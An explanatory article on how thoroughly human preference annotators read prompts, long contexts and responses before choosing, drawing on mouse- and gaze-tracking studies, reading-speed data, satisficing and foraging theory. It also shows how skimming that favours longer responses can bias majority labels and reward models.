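# How carefully preference annotators read prompts and long contexts before judging

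## What a preference annotator is asked to read

Preference annotators choose the best of two or more responses that a language model has produced for the same prompt. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these choices to train models and to compare them by how often people choose each model's responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the practice common. In this training method, a language model learns to earn high scores from a second model fitted to the human choices. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a proxy: nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers fit one to people's comparisons.

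A preference annotator should judge each response against its context, which is the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, and any attached documents. Their choice can reflect this material only if they have taken it in. Researchers have only recently measured directly how much of it annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first analysis of annotators' reading behavior.

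### One item from prompt to label

PreferRead, the dataset from that study, contains 1,000 comparisons. In one, the annotator must decide which response is more helpful to a user who wants interesting flavorings for beef patties. One response includes a question about whether the user wants a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, followed by a claim that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. After reading, the annotator picks a response and selects a reason from a short list with options such as "More Helpful" or "More Accurate". In this comparison, the annotator picked the response that mentions mayonnaise.

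The conversations in PreferRead come from an older dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. A crowdworker wrote a message to the model, saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The crowdworker had written the prompt and already seen the earlier turns, so only the two replies were new. For the PreferRead annotators, the prompt and earlier turns were new as well.

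In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA collection of over 40,000 comparisons, annotators also judged conversations they had not seen before. The prompts came from logs of real chatbot use, and three to five annotators judged each item. The context could run to 2,000 words, and the average item had 3.5 turns. Annotators evaluated only the final reply, but they had to consider the whole conversation and watch for contradictions with earlier turns. They marked their preference on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with a separate option for "Neither response is valid", and justified it in 10 to 50 words.

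Some tasks also come with attached documents. In *PADMÉ* (2026), annotators compare two conversations between a user and an AI agent. The agent's tool list, the policy it had to follow and any knowledge base are hidden behind buttons that the annotator can click to open. The instructions tell annotators that most pairs require none of this material.

### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. It takes a context x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

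P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A leads by one point, the model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts r to make the observed choices probable. For each labeled pair, the loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The training data leaves out much of what annotators express. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers indicate how strong their preferences were, but dropped the comparisons with the weakest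 preferences and treated the rest as equal binary labels.

Once trained, the reward model scores far more text than the annotators saw. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to a prompt and used the reward model to pick the one for further training. A habit in the annotators' labels can therefore affect the choice among many responses they never labeled.

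In the Bradley-Terry formula, the context x affects the predicted preference only by changing the gap between the scores of responses A and B. Any quantity that depends on x alone cancels when added to both scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* states in a formal proposition. Suppose, as an extreme case, that annotators ignored x and chose according to some quality s(y) of the response, such as its length or polish. A reward model with r(x, y) = s(y) would then fit their choices as well as any model could. The reward model would receive the full context during training, but using it would not improve the fit.

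Real annotators presumably fall somewhere between this case and perfect attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference labels as ground truth the way one treats the labels of a mathematical dataset. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

### Agreement and correctness

Developers often check labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same label to the same item. With two options, people flipping coins would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. One common correction is Krippendorff's alpha:

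α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. De Langis and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25 in PreferRead. If annotators use the two options equally often, that means they agree on roughly 62% of items.

Other projects report raw percentages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers comparing pairs of summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, rising to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.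 Discussion may have brought up things that one of them had missed, although people also tend to converge when they talk.

Annotators can all agree on a label that is wrong. Suppose a user attaches a thirty-page lease and asks whether they may keep a dog, which a clause on page 19 forbids. One response says yes in a well-organized paragraph, and the other says no in a clumsy one. Three annotators who never open the lease might all choose the first response, and a fourth who found the clause and chose the second would count as the outlier.

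Wang and colleagues report a high weighted Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.89. They calculated it after keeping the three annotations that agreed most for each item and discarding items where even those three were more than two points apart. This filtering probably removes many careless annotations, but in the lease example it would also remove the judgment of the only annotator who had read the lease.

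Shared errors do occur. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, though a single click would have exposed the error. The team had not expected them to do much fact-checking. An early RLHF paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), notes that if the same workforce supplies the training labels and evaluates the result, a good score shows only that the model matches that workforce's judgments, which may not capture what matters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether annotation responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency has many causes besides poor reading, so this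 figure shows how fragile a majority label can be, but not how many annotators skipped the text.

### Four meanings of careful reading

When people say that an annotator read carefully, they may mean any of four things. The annotator may have *looked* at page 19 of the lease, resting their eyes or mouse on its words. They may have *understood* it, and seen that a clause about "domestic animals" covers dogs. They may have *used* it, and chosen the response that answers no because of the clause. They may also have had a way to *record* what they noticed, which depends on the form's design.

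Looking at a text and understanding it call for different evidence. Mouse and gaze recordings measure looking. A typical measure is word coverage, which de Langis and colleagues define as the percentage of words on which the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds. A tired annotator can rest the mouse on every word and absorb little, so testing understanding takes something like comprehension questions, which de Langis and colleagues suggest adding for the later parts of responses.

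It is harder to establish whether an annotator used the context, because a correct choice may be luck. The cleanest test is to change the context, for example by rewriting page 19 to permit dogs, and see whether the annotator's choice flips. A judgment is context-grounded if it would change when the relevant part of the context changes. Neither full word coverage nor a perfect comprehension score guarantees this, since an annotator can understand the clause and still choose the better-written response.

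How annotators record what they notice has received too little attention. An annotator may find the relevant clause and see that both responses misreport it. If the form only allows a choice between A and B, the resulting label looks the same as one from someone who read nothing. Wang and colleagues gave annotators checkboxes for each response, including "Misses one or more specific prompt requirement(s)" and one for failing to address a false premise in the prompt. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on privacy in AI agents, annotators mark whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits relevant information, and describe in their own words what it leaked or left out. Sometimes, however, annotators should leave what they notice out of the judgment. In *PADMÉ*, they judge each pair on one named criterion, so they may have to prefer a conversation in which the agent failed at its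 task.

### How long a full reading takes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, and that most read between 175 and 300. Dividing an item's word count by these rates gives the time needed to read it once.

| Item | Words | At 300 words/min | At 238 words/min | At 175 words/min |
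|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average PreferRead item (prompt 84, responses 142 and 130) | 356 | 1.2 min | 1.5 min | 2.0 min |
| Average HelpSteer3-Preference item, general subset | about 1,000 | 3.3 min | 4.2 min | 5.7 min |
| 1,000-word prompt with two 400-word responses | 1,800 | 6.0 min | 7.6 min | 10.3 min |
| Context of 100,000 words, without responses | 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.0 hours | 9.5 hours |

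The HelpSteer3-Preference row gives word counts converted from character counts, at six characters per word including the space. PreferRead items are short partly because de Langis and colleagues excluded the longest tenth of the source material.

These times are more likely to be too low than too high, because they leave out rereading, checking facts, deciding and writing a justification. Brysbaert's participants were also mostly university students reading in their native language. In one study, students averaged 248 words per minute and a community sample averaged 218. People who speak English as a second language also read it more slowly, and the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference came from 77 countries and regions. Actual working times vary widely with the task, from a median of under 50 seconds per judgment in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) to 45–50 minutes for experts ranking three research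 reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026).

Annotators can't read the longest contexts within an hour and still understand them well. Reading 100,000 words in that time would take almost 1,700 words per minute, and Brysbaert cites an earlier review that found rates above 1,000 impossible without severe loss of understanding. Meta's developers also found reading time to be a problem when they prepared long-context examples for an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates sample answers. The contexts averaged about 37,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps 28,000 words, or two hours of reading each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls human annotation of such material "largely impractical", and the developers relied mostly on synthetic data instead.

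### When partial reading is enough

Annotators can sometimes choose the right label without reading everything. They are comparing responses, and as Lambert notes, the chosen response is often just better than the alternative and may not be correct. An annotator therefore needs to read only until nothing in the remaining text could change which response is better. One sentence may be enough if a response is in the wrong language. De Langis and colleagues considered it sometimes reasonable to decide after seeing a small share of the words, for instance when one response is far too wordy, and they excluded only trials in which the annotator had read less than 10% of the text.

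Annotators can also often skip most of a long document and still judge correctly. An annotator with a search box could look for "pet" and "animal" in the lease, read the clause on page 19, and choose correctly within a couple of minutes. The judgment would be based on the lease even though the annotator had read little of it, and reading the other 29 pages in full would not improve the label.

How much of a lease an annotator needs to read depends on what the user asked. For a question about one clause, reading that clause may be enough. If the user wants a summary, the annotator has to know the whole document to tell whether a response left out something important. The same applies to checking a claim that the lease does *not* mention something. Even when the question is whether a tenant can keep a dog, an annotator who stops at the pet clause on page 19 could miss an addendum on page 27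 that allows dogs under ten kilograms.

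## Why people stop reading early, and how that can bias a label

A simple stopping rule describes when it is worth looking for something like the addendum on page 27 of the lease. The annotator should read on as long as

expected gain in accuracy × value of a right label > cost of the reading time

Suppose a correct label is worth $1 to the annotator, their time is worth 20 cents a minute, and the rest of the text would take a minute to read. They should keep reading only if they expect it to raise their chance of choosing correctly by more than 20 percentage points.

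An annotator who is already 85% sure can become at most 15 percentage points surer by reading on, so they stop. The rule therefore predicts that people will abandon a clearly inferior response after a few lines and skip the ends of texts. By the last paragraph, most readers have formed a view, and writers tend to put important things first, so the remaining lines seem unlikely to change the choice.

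Annotators have to guess the expected gain from reading further, because they haven't read the text yet. An annotator who is 95% sure of a label stops at the same point whether or not that confidence is justified. In the lease example, annotators who find the well-organized "yes" convincing see no reason to open the lease. The expected gain also depends on how much a right label matters to the annotator. A wrong label may harm the developer's model, but that affects how long the annotator reads only if the annotator cares about the harm or the developer ties their pay to getting the label right.

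### Settling for good enough

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term satisficing, discusses George Stigler's theory of search, in which someone shopping for a used car keeps looking until the cost of another look equals its expected return. Simon had worked out an equivalent result for selling a house, but he doubted that people can follow such a rule, because they would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in situations that are already too complex for them. Annotators have the same problem, since they would need some idea of what is on the unread pages to know what reading them is worth.

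A person who satisfices doesn't need such an estimate. They take the first option that meets their aspiration level, which is their standard for what counts as good enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon gives the example of a seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price for a house and accepts the first offer above it. With experience, the standard rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are scarce.

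Simon also points out that if outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, someone who has found a satisfactory option cannot improve on it by gathering more information. Many annotators may be in roughly this position, since a label that just passes earns as much as a perfect one when a developer either accepts or rejects each label. If a correct label becomes more valuable, the stopping rule predicts that annotators will read more, while satisficing predicts that they will do so only if their idea of "good enough" changes.

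Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, applies satisficing to people answering questionnaires. A careful respondent interprets the question, searches their memory, forms a judgment from what they find, and matches it to one of the available answers. In *weak* satisficing, people go through all four steps with less care. In *strong* satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is difficult and when respondents are less able or less motivated, for example because they are tired or doubt that the survey will be useful. A preference annotator judging their fortieth long conversation of the day, in a field they barely know, would meet all of these conditions.

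### Moving on to the next item

Annotators who stop reading one item can usually start another. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, analyze this kind of choice with a theory that biologists developed for animals looking for food. A bird picking berries finds fewer and fewer on the same bush, and at some point does better by flying to the next. If it gains g(t) from t minutes on a bush and needs T minutes to reach another, its average rate of gain is

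R = g(t) / (t + T)

The rate is highest if the bird leaves when its current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate R. This is the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov proved in 1976. It implies that foragers should spend less time in each place when their surroundings are richer overall. Pirolli and Card used it to analyze a document browser that grouped texts into clusters. They calculated that if the browser listed the most relevant titles first, people would find more per minute and should spend less time on each cluster.

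Piece-rate pay gives annotators a similar reason to move on. Suppose an annotator earns $1 for each right label and nothing for a wrong one. Each item takes one minute to load and answer, plus one minute to skim or four minutes to read carefully. Skimming gives the right label 70% of the time, and careful reading gives it 90% of the time.

- Skimming earns 70 cents per two minutes, or $21 an hour.
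- Careful reading earns 90 cents per five minutes, or $10.80 an hour.

Skimming pays almost twice as much as careful reading, even though the developer pays only for right labels. Doubling the price to $2 would double both hourly incomes and leave the ratio between them unchanged. A higher price makes each right label more valuable, but it also raises what the annotator could earn by spending that time on another item. In this example, careful reading would pay better if annotators were penalized more than about $1.31 for each wrong label. An hourly wage would also help, since slow readers would no longer lose income, although they might still find the work tedious. The argument assumes that the annotator always has another item to label.

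People follow such calculations only loosely. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, Payne, Duggan and Neth had participants divide their time between two sets of letters, making as many words as they could from each. Participants spent more time on the more productive set, as the theory predicts. But they waited longer after their last word before giving up on the less productive set, whereas the marginal value theorem implies roughly equal waits. The researchers could explain most switches with a simpler rule, in which every success makes people more inclined to stay and every moment without one makes them less inclined to. An annotator using this rule might stop reading a lease after ten pages about rent and repairs, and miss the clause about dogs nine pages later.

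People also have to decide whether to open a document at all. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, use the term "information scent" for the cues that people rely on to guess how valuable a source is. For an attached document, the only cue may be the label on a button.

### What skimmers keep and what they lose

Skimming can be sensible when time is short. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) gave students two magazine articles of just over 3,000 words each, with a little over five minutes per article. Reading a whole article in that time would have required 600 words per minute. Students could skim one article as they liked. They could see only half of the other, which they read at their normal pace. They then judged whether 54 statements about each article were true or false. Duggan and Payne ran four versions of this experiment with 32 students each.

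In the first version, students learned more about the main ideas by skimming than by reading half the article. They recognized 83% of the true statements about these ideas after skimming, compared with 67% after reading half, and wrongly accepted about as many false ones (28% and 29%). Skimming gave no reliable advantage for minor details, or for conclusions that students had to infer from the text. This limits how much skimming can help with context-grounded judgment, which often depends on a minor detail, such as a lease's rule about dogs, and on an inference from it.

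The second version added an eye tracker. Skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of the page. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers read until they were learning too little per second, then jumped to the start of the next paragraph. Skimmers also spent longer on the early pages, but so did students reading half the text at normal speed, and some readers may have run out of time. Running out of time is a weaker explanation for the difference within paragraphs. Mouse recordings of preference annotators also show skipped words clustering at the ends of responses.

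It is less clear how well skimmers choose what to skip. In the eye-tracking experiment, students who saw only half of every paragraph remembered about as much as those who could skim freely, so skimming may help mainly because people sample the whole text. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne reanalyzed the eye movements and concluded that readers did direct their attention to the most important information. By contrast, *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* found that a sentence's importance had less influence on how long people looked at it when they skimmed than when they read for comprehension. Even readers who are good at finding a document's main points may miss what an annotator needs, because a detail that hardly matters to the document can determine the answer to the user's question.

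Skimmers may also make less use of the context they do see. In the eye-tracking experiments in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, context and errors in the text affected rereading less when people skimmed. The researchers took this as a sign that skimmers were connecting the text less with patient information and clinical knowledge.

Awkward navigation can remove the advantage of skimming. This happened in the third version of Duggan and Payne's experiment, where students could reach pages only by moving up and down a menu. The advantage returned in the fourth version, which had more direct links between pages. Annotators who have to click through several attached documents may face a similar obstacle.

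### When skimmers make the same mistake

If skimmers chose at random, their labels would add noise but would not favor either response. Oppenheimer (2009) describes this effect in psychology experiments, where participants who skim the instructions make the results noisier and force researchers to recruit more people. A developer could deal with this noise by buying more labels.

Krosnick's work gives reasons to expect that stopping early will bias answers in a particular direction. People who skip the hard steps of answering look for a cue that points to an answer they can easily choose and defend. They may also take the first reasonable option. In the studies Krosnick reviewed, every order effect favored the early options when respondents saw them in writing, and nearly all favored the last ones when interviewers read them aloud. Duggan and Payne's skimmers also showed a bias in two of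 the four experiments, where they were more inclined to answer "true" than students who had read half the text. In the first, skimmers accepted 40% of the false statements about minor details, compared with 32% for the students who had read half.

Preference annotators can see at a glance which response is longer, and they can defend choosing it by calling it more detailed. Experiments have found that annotators often favor longer responses.

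Consider a user who attaches a six-page medical summary and asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain. Page four lists warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen dangerous because the combination can cause serious bleeding. The longer response gives a thorough dosing schedule. The shorter one warns the user not to take ibuprofen without asking a doctor, and is clearly better. Suppose careful readers choose the shorter response 85% of the time, while skimmers, who favor length, choose it 30% of the time. If e is the share of careful readers, then

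share of right labels = 0.85e + 0.30(1 − e)

The share of correct labels is 63% when e = 0.6 and 46.5% when e = 0.3. The inputs are illustrative, not measured.

Developers often collect several labels per item and use the majority label. The table shows how often the majority would be right, assuming annotators judge independently. In the last row, skimmers choose at random instead of favoring the longer response.

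| Annotators | 1 label | 3 labels | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% careful, skimmers favor length | 63% | 69% | 82% | over 99% |
| 30% careful, skimmers favor length | 46.5% | 45% | 41% | 24% |
| 30% careful, skimmers guess | 60.5% | 66% | 76% | 98% |

The last two rows have the same number of careful readers. Extra labels help when skimmers guess, because the skimmers' errors cancel out and the careful minority decides the result. But when skimmers favor length, extra labels make the majority more likely to be wrong unless e exceeds about 0.36, the value at which 0.85e + 0.30(1 − e) = 0.5.

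A reward model trained on these labels would learn the same error. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that annotators choose with probability p scores ln(p / (1 − p)) points higher than the alternative. If everyone read carefully, the shorter response would lead by 1.73 points. With 60% careful readers, its lead would shrink to 0.53, and with 30%, the longer response would lead by 0.14. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make the estimated lead more precise without correcting the error.

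Skimmers can agree with each other more often than careful readers do. Two careful readers in the example would agree 74.5% of the time. If skimmers favored length strongly enough to choose the longer response 90% of the time, two of them would agree 82% of the time. Survey researchers have a similar concern. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes an experiment with students and paid online respondents and concludes, as its title indicates, that quick, "good enough" answers make a survey look more reliable than it is. *Satisficing*, a paper on how respondents cope with demanding questions, says the habit can seriously distort conclusions drawn from correlations.

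Skimming does much less harm when the longer response is also the better one. Suppose the medical summary listed nothing that made ibuprofen risky, so the thorough dosing schedule was the better response. Careful readers might again be right 85% of the time, and skimmers, still favoring length, would now be right 70% of the time. Cutting the share of careful readers from 60% to 30% would lower the share of right labels from 79% to 74.5%. When the context favored the shorter response, the same cut lowered it from 63% to 46.5%.

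A dataset made up mostly of such easy items can therefore look accurate. If the context favors the shorter response in one item out of five and the longer one in the rest, then with 30% careful readers about 69% of all labels are right. Yet most labels are wrong on the items where the context favors the shorter response, and only those items could train a reward model to put context ahead of length. Those items may also get fewer careful readers than average. The share of careful readers, e, can vary between items, since one person may read a short prompt in full and skim a long attachment. The stopping rule predicts this, because a longer context takes more time to read.

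## Recordings of gaze and mouse movement

The stopping rule predicts that annotators will skip the ends of responses and give up early on a response that looks clearly worse. Researchers can test this by recording where annotators look or point the mouse while judging. Four recent projects have made such recordings of people comparing texts written by language models. Only de Langis and colleagues, who built PreferRead, report how people read the prompt.

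### How researchers record reading

A reader's eyes jump from word to word, and the reader takes in text only during the pauses between jumps, called fixations. An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates where each fixation falls. The data show how long someone looked at each word, where they went back, and which words they never fixated.

These estimates can be off by a line. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people in a laboratory with a tracker that took 60 measurements a second. Recorded gaze tends to drift up or down the screen, so a fixation on one line can appear on the next. If a fixation appeared further to the right than the previous one and on a different line, they therefore moved it to the previous fixation's line. This correction makes sense for someone who reads line by line, but it would make a skimmer who jumps down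 and to the right look like someone who kept reading the same line.

Eye trackers also require people to come to a laboratory and sit still. Webcams avoid this but are less precise. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded online workers with WebGazer, which learns to estimate gaze from webcam images after a short calibration. They used large text and wide line spacing, asked workers to keep their heads inside a green box on the screen, and accepted a calibration accuracy as low as 70%. De Langis and colleagues decided against webcams because unreliable calibration makes them poorly suited to tracking the small eye movements of reading. Webcam recordings can probably show which of two responses someone is looking at, and roughly which part of it, but not which words.

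De Langis and colleagues tracked the mouse instead. They blurred all the text on the page except for a small area around the pointer, so annotators had to move the mouse along the lines to read. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) introduced this method and tested it on an English text collection for which eye-tracking data already existed. The time people spent on each word with the mouse correlated well with the time other readers had spent looking at it. The correlation was higher than for self-paced reading, an older method in which readers press a key to bring up the next piece of text. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) calls one of the resulting measures "reveal time" as a reminder that it comes from mouse movements, not eye movements.

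The difference matters most for people who read fast. In the validation study, readers sometimes stopped on individual words and sometimes swept the mouse over the text at a fairly constant pace, slowing where it was difficult. De Langis and colleagues ignore any stop shorter than 160 milliseconds. Someone who swept over a response at a steady 400 words per minute would spend 150 milliseconds on each word and have a word coverage of zero, although they might have picked up the gist. Coverage therefore measures careful reading better than it measures skimming.

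Blurring may also change how much people read. It slows them down, and according to the stopping rule, people should stop sooner when each additional line takes longer. They also can't glance ahead for a keyword, although they can still see how long each response is. But the small window may help some people concentrate. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, 20 people commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because they felt more focused; seven disliked it because it slowed them down; and five were neutral. The validation experiments compared reading times for individual words, so they don't show whether annotators give up sooner on a blurred response than on a normal one.

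### What annotators read in PreferRead

De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Each judged ten pairs of responses, and each of the 1,000 pairs had three annotators. The instructions were to read as normally as possible, and to read the dialogue and both responses carefully. Everyone received $3 for a tutorial and ten items averaging 300 to 350 words. Reading all ten once at 238 words per minute would take 13 to 15 minutes. Because the payment was fixed, annotators who read less earned more per hour, as in the piece-rate example.

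Annotators' mouse pointers rested on an average of 59% of the words in prompts and 55% of the words in responses. They may have read more than this, because readers barely pause on words such as "a" and "the". De Langis and colleagues expected coverage well below 100%. In the laboratory recordings, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers never fixated on about 51% of the words in responses averaging only 58 words. Most of these readers presumably finished such short texts. Coverage of 55% is therefore compatible with ordinary reading, though mouse and eye measurements are not strictly comparable.

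The position of the missing words is better evidence that annotators skipped text. Annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, apart from the label "Assistant:", and skipped more as it went on. If they had only passed over words like "a" and "the", the gaps would have been spread fairly evenly. The increase was steeper in rejected responses. On average, annotators skipped 21.7 words in the response they rejected (about 17%, based on average response length) and 15.6 in the one they chose (about 11%). Both shares are far below the 45% of words not covered according to the coverage measure, so the skipped-word counts must use a looser standard for what was read, perhaps including words on which the mouse rested only briefly.

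De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators often recognize the worse response early and then stop reading it. This fits the stopping rule, but stopping early could also cause the rejection. For example, a clumsy response to the lease question might mention the clause on page 19 only in its last sentence. An annotator who stops before that sentence may reject the response because they haven't seen its main strength. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations because they show which words an annotator skipped, but not when the annotator decided.

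De Langis and colleagues found that annotators re-read the prompt or a response in 54% of trials. The researchers counted a visit only if it lasted at least a second, which excludes accidental mouse movements. Annotators re-read the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, perhaps as a last check before submitting. They re-read the rejected response less often, so they were less likely to notice if they had dismissed it too soon. Re-reading was no more common when the two responses were similar in meaning, which is surprising if people re-read mainly to help with close decisions.

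Krosnick's work on satisficing suggests that hurried annotators might favor whichever response comes first. De Langis and colleagues randomized the order of the responses and found no such bias. This is some evidence against the crudest kind of satisficing, at least among annotators who were told to read carefully and knew the interface was tracking their mouse.

The low rate of re-reading for prompts is harder to interpret because the prompts were short, and most people can remember the point of a short text while they read two responses. With a 2,000-word context, like the longest ones Wang and colleagues gave their annotators, someone who never looked back would have to rely on memory for most details.

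Annotators may also read some parts of a prompt more closely than others. In one example from de Langis and colleagues, a user asks how many egg yolks to eat a day, gets a rambling answer, and asks a follow-up question. The annotator spent more time on the user's questions than on the assistant's earlier answer. Most of the time this is a sensible way to find out what the user wants, but it could cause an annotator to miss that a new response contradicts the earlier one. We can't tell from one example how common this pattern is, but the data are public, so other researchers could compare the coverage of user and assistant turns across all 1,000 items.

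The recordings also suggest that total time is a poor guide to how much of a text someone has read. Annotators averaged 315 or 338 milliseconds per word on the responses, depending on whether they agreed with each other. If this average includes all the words, that is 178 to 190 words per minute, slower than Brysbaert's average of 238 for reading a text in full. Yet they tended to skip the ends of the responses. The slow pace may come from re-reading and from moving a mouse along the lines.

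### Whether skimming harmed the labels

De Langis and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who chose the same response with pairs who did not. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed. Looping, their term for going back and forth between the two responses, happened in 18% of trials and was more common among annotators who disagreed. These annotators also read about 7% more slowly and moved between the prompt and responses slightly more often (2.56 times on average, compared with 2.42).

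All of these differences are small. The gap in the number of moves, for example, is about a seventh of a standard deviation. The statistical tests seem to treat pairs of annotators as independent, although the same three people supply all three pairs for an item, so the results are probably less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The direction of the differences still makes sense, because someone who loops or reads slowly may be struggling with a close call, and people disagree more about close calls. The differences therefore don't show that annotators should read faster.

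Word coverage was almost the same for pairs who agreed (58%) and pairs who did not (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality. This cautious claim is defensible, but the result is weak evidence that skimming is harmless.

One problem is that people skim for different reasons. Some skim because they are careless, which should reduce agreement. People also skim when one response is obviously better, and nearly everyone agrees on those items. These effects can cancel out. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which careful reading helps a lot on hard items.

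| Situation | Share of annotator pairs | Word coverage | Chance that the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Hard item, both read carefully | 30% | 70% | 65% |
| Hard item, both skim | 30% | 50% | 50% |

On hard items, annotators who skim agree no more often than they would by chance. Yet average coverage is nearly the same among pairs who agree (55.9%) and pairs who disagree (56.3%), so a researcher who looked only at these averages would miss the harm from skimming. To detect it, they would have to compare annotators who read more and less of the same item, or at least of items of similar difficulty.

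The other problem is that annotators who agree can both be wrong, and PreferRead has no answer key to reveal these errors. The closest substitute is the original dataset's label, which comes from a single crowdworker. The new annotators matched it 59% of the time, but de Langis and colleagues do not report whether those who read more matched it more often.

Average coverage also treats all words alike, whereas a label may depend on one sentence. De Langis and colleagues checked whether annotators who agreed had focused on the same words. The overlap was 16% for pairs who agreed and 13% for pairs who disagreed, and the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. So annotators often reached the same verdict after focusing on largely different words. The quality of each response may have been visible throughout its text, or both annotators may have relied on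 something they could see without reading closely, such as length. De Langis and colleagues warn that annotators who skip the ends of responses could overlook relevant information.

### People judging answers to their own questions

Chang and colleagues studied people who judged answers to their own questions. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 conversations between 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, and language models. Workers picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, asked at least three questions about it, and rated each answer before asking the next. In about half the tasks, they compared two answers side by side. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. The text was not blurred, so they could read without moving the mouse.

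Workers paid most attention to the early part of a response, as in PreferRead, though where they looked also depended on the layout. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but on the left-hand one their attention shifted to the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few. They also read the left-hand response faster. Workers quickly reached the end of short responses and went back over them, but they progressed more slowly through long ones and spent more of their time near the beginning.

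Individual workers differed a lot in how they read. Chang and colleagues grouped the gaze recordings by their shape over time. Some workers read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and others read the response and then paused to rate it or type the next question. One group barely read the response, even though they had chosen the topic and written the question, so a personal interest in the answer did not guarantee that they would read it. But webcam errors can make it look as if someone wasn't reading, and the workers may have been less curious because they were being paid to ask questions.

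The same uncertainty affects the quality checks. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below a minimum for either the amount of gaze data inside the response boxes or the share of characters they had viewed, but some of them may have had a bad camera or poor lighting. The researchers then checked the short summaries that workers had to write after each conversation, and removed 24 workers for weak or noncommittal ones. These workers were 29% of the workforce but had done 9.4% of the tasks, so an estimate of careless reading depends heavily on whether it counts workers or tasks.

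Chang and colleagues also used 695 side-by-side comparisons to test whether reading behavior can predict which response a worker prefers. Models given only the question and the two responses predicted the choice about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, reached 64% when it also used gaze and mouse data. The most useful data were how long workers spent on each response and how far they read. Workers tended to prefer the response they had read further into.

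The gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new data, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. When the model used all the features instead, accuracy was 61%, still above the 55% for text alone.

Accuracy fell from 64% to 61% without the mouse data, but only to 63% without the gaze data. The pointer and the eyes were often in different places on short responses, but they moved together on longer ones because workers had to bring the mouse to the text box to scroll. Ordinary mouse recordings may therefore work better for long texts than for short ones.

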